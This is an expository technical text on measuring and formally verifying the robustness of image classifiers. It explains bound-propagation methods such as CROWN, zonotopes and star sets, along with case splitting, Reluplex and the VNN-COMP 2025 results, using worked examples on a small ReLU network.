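| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
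| ImageNet | maximum, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The Euclidean and ImageNet figures are for MeanSparse networks and come from AutoAttack alone, so they may be too high. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack reduced the MeanSparse result from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the result for the network MeanSparse was meant to improve.

The leaderboard may also lag behind research, since Bunzel notes that the newest network on it dates from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for the main CIFAR-10 setting, but the April 2026 list does not include their network. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% in the maximum norm, with a billion-parameter network trained on a billion pictures. The researchers measured both results themselves.

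These networks are robust because they were trained on adversarial examples, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared the networks on RobustBench with normally trained ones of the same design. On average, the robust networks were between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the data set and norm.

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly throughout the perturbation set, because a stronger attack could lower it. For one small network on the leaderboard, the true share lies between 32.24%, the share for which the network's designers proved robustness, and 32.64%, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. However, its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. The leaderboard gives no proven figure for the network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and its true share could be far lower.

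### Blur, weather and small shifts

Blur and bad weather affect all cameras, including the majority that will never face an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test of how well networks handle such conditions. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, still had about 77% of the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on these pictures.

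Larger networks have since done much better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 networks and reports a failure rate on ImageNet-C of 39.3% for a ResNet-50 and 9.6% for the best, DINOv2-G. Size seems to account for part of the difference, since the four versions of DINOv2 learned from the same collection of pictures and their failure rates fall from 28.3% for the smallest to 9.6% for the largest. Networks can also improve without more training pictures, as failure rates among those trained only on the standard ImageNet set range from 56.9% to 17.4%.

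These figures are averages over artificial distortions, so they can be low even if the network fails often in one kind of weather. For a safety argument, the results for each distortion and strength are more useful than the average, because engineers can see where performance starts to fall and compare that point with the conditions they expect.

Small shifts and rotations have so few parameters that testers can search them almost exhaustively. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, combined with every whole-degree rotation from −10 to 10, give 7 × 7 × 21 = 1,029 versions of a picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that a grid search of this kind fooled networks far more often than random choices from the same range (*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, 2019). It also did better than gradient search, which tended to get stuck. A grid leaves small gaps between its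 points, which a verifier could try to check.

### Statistical guarantees for large networks

Samples can also support a formal certificate if the claim is statistical. One method is conformal prediction. To apply it to a perturbation set, the tester chooses a distribution over the set, such as the uniform one, and draws n calibration inputs from it. The tester scores each input by how close the network comes to violating the property. For a classifier, the score could be the highest output for any wrong category minus the output for the correct one, which is negative when the answer is right. The tester then takes the k-th smallest score as a limit, q.

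For a new input from the same distribution, the score is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), because its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With n = 999 and k = 990, this lower bound is 99%. If q is negative, the network is right on the new input with at least that probability.

The proof assumes only that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof assumes nothing about the network's size, weights or smoothness, so the method works on a large network without changing it.

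The 99% is an average over the draw of both the calibration inputs and the new input, so an unlucky calibration sample can give a limit that is too low. A stricter guarantee treats the two draws separately. If the tester takes the highest of 3,000 calibration scores as the limit, there is a 95% chance of drawing a calibration sample for which at most 0.1% of inputs in the distribution exceed that limit. This is the 3/n rule, so lowering the share to one in a billion would again take three billion samples.

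The verification tool NNV includes a conformal method. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this method can scale better to larger networks and input sets than the tool's other methods but provides only probabilistic guarantees. In the competition, tools must determine whether a property holds for every input, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. A tool that answered "holds" on statistical evidence would lose those 150 points if another tool found a valid counterexample.

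In high dimensions, the small share left out can contain all the adversarial examples. In the earlier example of a unit with 1,000 inputs, the worst change moved the sum by 1, but the largest movement in 3,000 random trials would be only about 0.1. A certificate with 0.1 as its limit would be true, even though the worst case would be ten times as large. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling and covers the worst case, but it certifies a modified classifier.

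The share of values left out of the guarantee is easier to accept when the claim concerns a single parameter, such as a brightness change between −0.2 and 0.2. Drawing 3,000 values uniformly gives 95% confidence that the changes that may exceed the limit span at most 0.0004 in total. A failure in such a narrow range could still matter if the lighting stayed within it.

Conformal prediction can also attach a set of possible labels to each answer, chosen to contain the correct label with, say, 90% probability. Here the calibration inputs are labelled pictures, and the 90% is an average over all the pictures the network might receive. If a tenth of these come from night driving, the sets could miss the correct label for every night picture and still reach 90% by including it for every daytime picture. Separate calibration for night driving would prevent this, but it requires enough labelled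 night pictures.

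## Bounding a network's output over a whole region

A verifier covers every input in a region by calculating with the whole region at once, whereas testing examines inputs one at a time and a statistical certificate leaves out some share of them. For each layer, the verifier constructs a simpler set, called a relaxation, that contains every value the layer can produce. It then finds the largest output that the relaxation allows. Because the relaxation contains every true value, the network's true maximum can't exceed this bound, but it may be well below it.

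A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
y = h₁ + h₂.

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The network's largest output y is 2, which it gives everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. Splitting the region into cases proves that no input gives more. An engineer who doesn't know this maximum has to find an upper bound on y some other way.

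### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes a lower and upper bound for each number in the network, layer by layer. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU turns that range into 0 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 2, and y is between 0 and 4.

Every step is correct, but the bound is twice the true maximum. The first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). Because the units share their inputs, a sum of 4 would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Calculating each unit's range separately leaves out this constraint.

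Interval arithmetic would give loose bounds even without the ReLUs. In that case, y would be (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic would give −4 to 4. The looseness also compounds with depth. Ten successive layers that each compute the sum and difference of two numbers multiply the original inputs by 32, but interval arithmetic widens the ranges by a factor of 1,024.

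Computing interval bounds takes little more time than running the network twice, and it works for almost any kind of layer. The bounds are often too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, but designers can train a network so that they stay tight. They are also a useful first step for better methods, because they quickly reveal many of the units that stay at zero or stay positive across the whole region.

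### A straight line above each ReLU

A more accurate method expresses each unit as a formula in the inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel. This is easy for the weighted sums, which are already linear. For the ReLU, the verifier substitutes a straight line that is never below it. If the incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest such line is

u(z − l) / (u − l).

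For a range from −2 to 2, this is z/2 + 1. The line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and is 1 too high at z = 0. Applied to both units, it gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. That removes half the excess in the interval bound. The other half remains because the lines are too high in the middle. At (1, 0), for example, both sums are 1, and the line gives 1.5 for each unit instead of 1.

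Using a smaller region can eliminate this error. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their input on unchanged. The method then needs no substitution and gives the exact formula, y = 2x₁, and the exact maximum, 2. Interval arithmetic still gives 3 for this smaller region. The accuracy of a linear bound therefore depends heavily on how many units can switch within the region.

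### Passing lines back through many layers

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a method called CROWN. It bounds each unit's output between two lines and works backwards from the network's output. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) describe another well-known method, DeepPoly, as the same analysis.

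To find an upper bound, CROWN starts by writing the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line, because underestimating a unit with a negative weight overestimates the sum. This gives a linear formula in the units of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the formula contains only the inputs. The formula's maximum over a box is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For x₁ + 2, with the centre at (0, 0) and ε = 1, that is 2 + 1 = 3.

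Suppose the example network has another unit behind the first two, g = max(0, y − 1). To draw a line above it, CROWN needs the range of y − 1. Since y is at least 0 and at most 3, the range is −1 to 2, and the line is 2y/3. Replacing y with its own upper formula gives

g ≤ 2(x₁ + 2)/3 ≤ 2.

The true maximum is 1, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3. Each additional layer needs ranges for its units, and computing them takes more passes back to the inputs, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. LeCates and Wu describe a faster variant that uses interval ranges for the inner units and makes only the final pass. In this example, it would use the range −1 to 3, which raises the line and loosens the bound on g from 2 to 2.25.

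The computation is fast because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications. Zhang and colleagues report bounds for networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also covers smooth units such as tanh, using other pairs of lines.

The choice of lower line leaves room for improvement. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. In the example, using the same slope for both units gives

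y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. CROWN chooses each unit's slope by a rule meant to keep the line close to the ReLU. But for a range from −2 to 2, every slope leaves the same area between the line and the ReLU, so closeness alone doesn't determine which slope is best.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Each slope stays between 0 and 1, so the bound is valid at every step and the user can stop whenever it is tight enough. The slopes of the lower bounds also affect upper bounds. For h₁ − h₂, whose true maximum is 2, a slope of 1 for the second unit gives an upper bound of 3, and a slope of 0 gives 2. LeCates and Wu report that α-CROWN underlies the two best tools in each of the last two VNN-COMP competitions.

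For a classifier, the verifier should bound the difference between two outputs directly. If the correct category's output were y + 0.5 and another's were y, their separate ranges would overlap, but the difference would always be 0.5. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, adds such differences to the network as one more linear layer, so the shared terms cancel in the backward pass.

### Zonotopes and star sets

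Other methods carry a set of possible values forward from layer to layer. One such set is a zonotope, which is described by a centre and several directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope whose directions lie along the coordinate axes. Because different units can depend on the same coefficient, a zonotope can preserve relationships between units that would be lost by keeping a separate range for each unit.

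A ReLU that can switch adds a new coefficient for the error. The first unit in the example lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, where z = x₁ + x₂, so the zonotope represents it as

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2,

with e₁ between −1 and 1. With a similar formula for h₂, the sum is y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that the zonotope is equivalent to upper and lower lines with the same slope. CROWN removed this restriction, and Zhang and colleagues found that it could certify radii up to 26% larger than an earlier method with equal slopes.

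A star set also has a centre and directions, but its coefficients may obey any list of linear inequalities. The verification tool NNV uses them, and Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the v's are the directions, and P and q hold the inequalities. With these inequalities, a star can include three limits on each ReLU at once: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ z/2 + 1. Together the limits enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. In the example, they give y a range of 0 to 3.

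The extra accuracy takes longer to compute, because finding the range of a star requires solving linear programs, whereas the range of a zonotope follows from adding up the sizes of its coefficients. Tumlin and colleagues note that the linear programs take longer to solve as the number of coefficients grows. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, rank boxes as the least accurate and most efficient, followed by zonotopes and then more general polytopes. This ranking doesn't hold for every bound. In the example, the box gives the better lower limit, 0 against −1, and the zonotope gives the better upper limit. Both are sound, so a verifier can combine them to obtain a range of 0 to 3 without solving a linear program.

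### Bounds from the Lipschitz constant

An upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant also limits the output. The example network outputs 0 at the centre, (0, 0), and every input in the region is within 1 of the centre in the maximum norm, so y is at most L.

The quickest way to find such an L is to multiply the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the greatest factor by which it can enlarge a change. When changes are measured in the maximum norm, this factor is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights going into any one unit, which is 2 for both the hidden and output layers. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so L is 2 × 2 = 4, and the bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic.

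The true constant is 2. Where both units are active, y = 2x₁, and where only one is active, y changes by at most the sum of the two input changes. This constant gives a bound of 2 on y, which is exact. The product overestimates the constant because the input change that most affects the first layer does not produce the change that most affects the next.

The bound also depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, each layer has norm √2, and the product of these norms, 2, is the exact Lipschitz constant. But the corners of the box are √2 from the centre, so the bound on y is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is slightly tighter than the 3 from straight lines.

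Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how loose the product bound becomes in trained networks. Their networks had 20 units per layer and two inputs, so that a fine grid search could estimate the true Lipschitz constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which accounts for how well each layer's output lines up with the next layer's most sensitive direction.

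| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip bound | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

For the deepest network, the product was more than a thousand times the estimate. For AlexNet, the product was 36 million, and SeqLip reduced it to about 5 million. Scaman and Virmaux could not determine how far these values are from the true constant, but neither value is small enough to certify a useful radius. With a constant of 5 million, a change of one millionth in the input could move the output by as much as 5.

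They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Approximating the constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows, under standard assumptions, that no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three layers it is NP-hard to approximate it within any constant factor, including in the maximum norm. These results concern the worst cases, so a method may still do well on a particular network.

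Sampling gives quick estimates, but they can be too low. Zhou and colleagues cite CLEVER, a statistical method that can considerably underestimate the Lipschitz constant even for small networks. They consider an underestimate the more serious error because it can hide a real danger, whereas an overestimate causes false alarms.

Semidefinite programming gives sound bounds that are often much tighter than the product. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If the incoming sum changes by Δz and the unit's output by Δh, then (Δh)² ≤ Δh × Δz. Adding this inequality for the two units in the example gives

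(Δh₁)² + (Δh₂)² ≤ Δx₁(Δh₁ + Δh₂) + Δx₂(Δh₁ − Δh₂).

Let s be the size of Δh₁ + Δh₂, which is the change in y, and t the size of Δh₁ − Δh₂. If neither input changes by more than 1, the inequality becomes (s² + t²)/2 ≤ s + t, which is the same as

(s − 1)² + (t − 1)² ≤ 2.

So s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The argument scales to changes of any size, so the Lipschitz constant has the same upper bound. The product gives a bound of 4, and the true value is 2.

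For a larger network, a computer searches for the best way to combine such inequalities. This becomes difficult as the network grows, because the basic form of the program uses a matrix with a row and a column for every unit. A network with 10,000 units, which CROWN can handle in about a minute, would need a matrix with 100 million entries.

### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle around each ReLU is the smallest convex set that contains its graph, so no convex relaxation that treats the ReLU as a function of its incoming sum alone can be tighter. In the example, both incoming sums are 1 at the input (1, 0), and the triangle allows each unit any value between 1 and 1.5. The combination h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 therefore satisfies every limit, although the network never produces it. Any method that uses only these triangles must allow for y = 3.

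Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier and show that it applies to a large family of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, as well as methods that solve the equivalent dual problem. This left open whether the fast methods were already close to the barrier or whether a better choice of lines would bring large gains. To find out, they computed the best possible bound in the family by solving a linear program for each limit on each unit. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

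The table gives some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Robust error is the share of test pictures that the network misclassifies, or could misclassify after a change of up to ε per pixel. An exact solver had up to an hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, only a range for the true value is known.

| Training | ε | Errors found by PGD | True robust error | Best single-neuron bound | Fast single-neuron bound |
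|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the best possible bound improves on the fast one but is still far from the true value. The third network was much easier to certify because its training had reduced the bound itself. The barrier is therefore a more serious problem for someone who has to verify an existing network than for someone who can choose how to train it.

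Salman and colleagues also found that, for the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change with which PGD caused an error was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest radius that single-neuron methods could certify. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Some of this gap may arise because PGD can miss smaller harmful changes.

### Ways past the barrier

One solution, used in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), is to relax each unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it, still handling one unit at a time. The line z/2 + 1 depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, but the individual inputs also have limits. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂, which is never negative, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. By the same reasoning, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. In the paper's experiments, a fast method based on such bounds proved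 more than the best possible method restricted by the barrier.

Multi-neuron methods instead limit several units jointly. In the example, |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. This excludes the impossible combination h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, which both triangles allow.

A network has a vast number of possible groups of units, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint limits only for two or three units that seem to cause the most looseness. For each form of limit they consider, the number of limits to compute rises from 4 for two units to 20 for three and 72 for four.

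In one small example, the task is to prove that an output never falls below zero. DeepPoly's lower bound is −0.15, which is too low to prove this. Eight joint limits on two units raise the bound to 0.1, which proves the claim.

They then added the method to Marabou, a verifier that also splits problems into cases, and tried 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks with a time limit of nearly four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone and 301 when it also used the joint limits at the start. With joint limits for nearly all units, it solved only 94, because computing them took so long. The selective method was slower than DeepPoly on many easy queries, where DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough. The networks were small, most with no more than 100 units per layer, so the results don't show that the method would work for a large camera network.

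### When a bound does not prove the claim

For the example network, a verifier that uses intervals or single lines can only return "unknown" for both the requirement y ≤ 2.5, which is true, and y ≤ 1.5, which is false. A search for counterexamples would refute y ≤ 1.5 as soon as it tested (1, 0). It would find no counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but proving that requirement takes a tighter bound, such as the 2.41 from the semidefinite argument.

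On real networks, many claims that a bound fails to prove are true. For the adversarially trained network in Salman and colleagues' table, the best single-neuron bound certified about 38% of the test pictures and PGD found errors on 16%, leaving 46% undecided. The exact solver showed that the true robust error was at most 34.37%, so the network handled more than a quarter of all the pictures correctly throughout the region even though the bound was too loose to prove it.

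In another example, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer change slightly, as happens when a computer stores them with less precision. Their star-set method certified 69 of 100 digit images, while an older method certified 13. At least 56 of the older method's failures therefore came from its loose bounds rather than from the network. The star-set method left 31 images uncertified, which Tumlin and colleagues classify as unknown, not unsafe.

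An engineer who reports verification results should state how many claims the verifier proved, how many a counterexample refuted, and how many remain undecided. Counting undecided claims as failures can get a sound network rejected, and leaving them out of the total inflates the share of proved claims.

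## Exact verification by splitting into cases

A verifier that can't prove a claim over a whole region can divide the region into parts and try again on each. Fewer ReLU units can switch within a smaller part, so the bounds there are often tighter. If the verifier proves the claim in every part, the claim holds for the whole region.

### Three cases for the small network

The earlier example network computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The claim y ≤ 2 is true, but bounding each unit from above by a straight line proves only y ≤ 3.

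If the verifier splits on h₁, it handles the inputs where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 (h₁ is off) separately from those where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 (h₁ is on).

- **h₁ off:** y = h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2.
- **h₁ on:** y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which is at most 3.

The bound settles the case where h₁ is off. When h₁ is on, the bound is no tighter than before, so the verifier splits that case again according to whether h₂ is on or off.

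- **h₁ on, h₂ off:** y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- **h₁ on, h₂ on:** y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The three final cases cover every input, and y is at most 2 in each, which proves the claim. Trying every combination of on and off would have taken four cases. In larger networks, the method has to avoid checking a far larger share of the combinations, since the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90.

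Splitting can also refute a false claim. Once the verifier fixes every unit as on or off, the output is linear in the inputs, and a linear program finds its exact maximum and an input that reaches it. For the false claim y ≤ 1.5, the case with both units on gives the counterexample (1, 0), where y is 2. The number of combinations is finite, so the procedure is complete, meaning that it always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

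### Reluplex

Reluplex, a verifier introduced by Katz and colleagues in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and puts off splitting as long as possible. It treats each unit's incoming sum z and its output h as separate variables, and at first leaves out the condition h = max(0, z). It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs, one at a time, the units that violate the condition.

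In the example, suppose Reluplex is looking for an input with y ≥ 2.5. At (1, 0.5) the two sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so h₁ = 1.5 is correct, but h₂ would have to be 1 to reach the target. Lowering h₂ to its correct value, 0.5, forces h₁ up to 2. Raising x₂ to 1 makes h₁ correct, but it also reduces the second sum to 0, so h₂ is wrong again and should be 0. Reluplex splits only on units that it has repaired too many times.

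Kaulen and colleagues report that the original run times on the ACAS Xu networks ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries didn't finish. Their 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 queries about the same networks and properties. Three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The fastest proofs took under two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

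### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C".

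A ReLU network can encode these conditions. Let the inputs a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it is met. To rule out values in between, the network also computes

max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1)

for a, and the same for every other input. This is zero only at 0 and 1. An algorithm that could always determine whether all these quantities can be zero at the same input would therefore solve 3-SAT.

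If, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem, then no complete verifier is fast on every query. But this concerns the hardest queries and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 queries built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools answered all of them. A sound verifier can still be fast on every query if it is allowed to return "unknown".

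### Mixed-integer programs

Instead of writing a special algorithm, one can translate the network for an existing solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. For each unit that can switch, the translation adds a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit becomes four inequalities:

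h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ u × a,
h ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and when a = 1, they force h to equal z, so the translation is exact.

The solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the last two inequalities become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the straight-line bound from before. The solver therefore starts from the same bound, y ≤ 3, and then splits on whether a is 0 or 1.

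Narrow ranges for z make the starting bound tighter. They are also more likely to exclude zero, in which case the unit needs no whole-number variable. König, Bosman and colleagues note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024) that mixed-integer programs tend to need a lot of processor time and memory. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses them only for smaller networks, after computing narrow ranges by a faster method.

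### Branch and bound

Most modern verifiers combine splitting with fast bounds, in a procedure called branch and bound. They keep a list of parts of the region that are still undecided, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeat these steps:

1. Take a part from the list and bound the output over it.
2. If the bound proves the claim there, discard the part.
3. If the verifier finds an input in the part that violates the claim, stop and report the counterexample.
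4. Otherwise, split the part in two and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved the claim. Many tools also search for counterexamples with methods such as PGD, since finding one makes further splitting unnecessary.

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds on a graphics processor (GPU). Its software library can process up to hundreds of thousands of parts at once, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This is possible because the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program for each part.

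The bound for each part still has to use the conditions that define that part. When h₁ is off, for instance, x₁ + x₂ is at most zero. Suppose a network's output in this part is at most 3x₁ + x₂, which can be as large as 4 over the whole box. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 never lowers this formula's value within the part, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2x₁, and the bound falls from 4 to 2. α,β-CROWN uses gradient methods to adjust β together with the slopes of its lower lines.

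### Where to split

Splitting on a poorly chosen unit can double the number of parts while barely tightening the bounds. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the straight line above it is too high by at most −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for a range from −2 to 2. Multiplying this by the unit's weight in the output roughly estimates how much a split could tighten the bound. If the weight is 0.01, splitting on that unit first is unlikely to help much.

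A verifier can also split the range of an input. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example, it could divide x₁ at 0 and 0.5. The straight-line bounds for the three boxes are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, all below 2.5. But with these lines, no finite number of boxes proves y ≤ 2, which splitting on the units proved in three cases. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) always has inputs on both sides of the crease x₁ = x₂, so the line above h₂ is slightly too high there.

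Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The verifier PyRAT can therefore split the inputs of small networks and the units of larger ones. CORA splits both inputs and units.

Verifiers can also reuse results from one part in others. Suppose a verifier has shown that no counterexample has the first unit on and the second off. The on-off variables of any counterexample must then satisfy a₁ ≤ a₂. Adding this inequality, called a cutting plane, removes some of the fractional values that make the bounds loose, but no real counterexamples.

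In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse these findings from one query to the next. If a combination of on and off units allows no counterexample in a large box, it allows none in a smaller box inside that one. Finding the largest safe radius around an input takes many related queries. Reusing the excluded combinations made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on tasks of this kind.

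### The 2025 competition

In VNN-COMP 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven on rented computers of equal cost, either with 64 virtual processor cores or with fewer cores and a GPU. There were 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 additional ones. The time limits for all the queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

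Under the scoring described earlier, one wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones. An answer of "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which made 1,600 the highest possible total on the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Score | Answers credited | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
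| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The two columns of wrong answers, which also include missing counterexamples, come from different checks. The official ranking used the exact check, in which a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers reran the network on it. The other check allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, because rounding can differ between computers.

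These are the shares of queries that the three highest-ranked tools solved on ten regular benchmarks and, in the last row, an additional one:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
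| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
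| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| Photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |

Across all 16 regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the queries, and every one it left open was about classifying images.

The percentages are shares of queries solved, not certified accuracies. For several image benchmarks, the designers removed queries that a simple version of CROWN could prove, which lowers the share solved. In the vision-transformer benchmark, they also removed pictures for which PGD found a counterexample. Participants proposed many of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team was responsible for several, including three of the four sets of photographs in the table.

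### Wrong proofs

Most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as unsound. On the sentence benchmark, 403 of its answers were wrong under the check with tolerance, although the networks have only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

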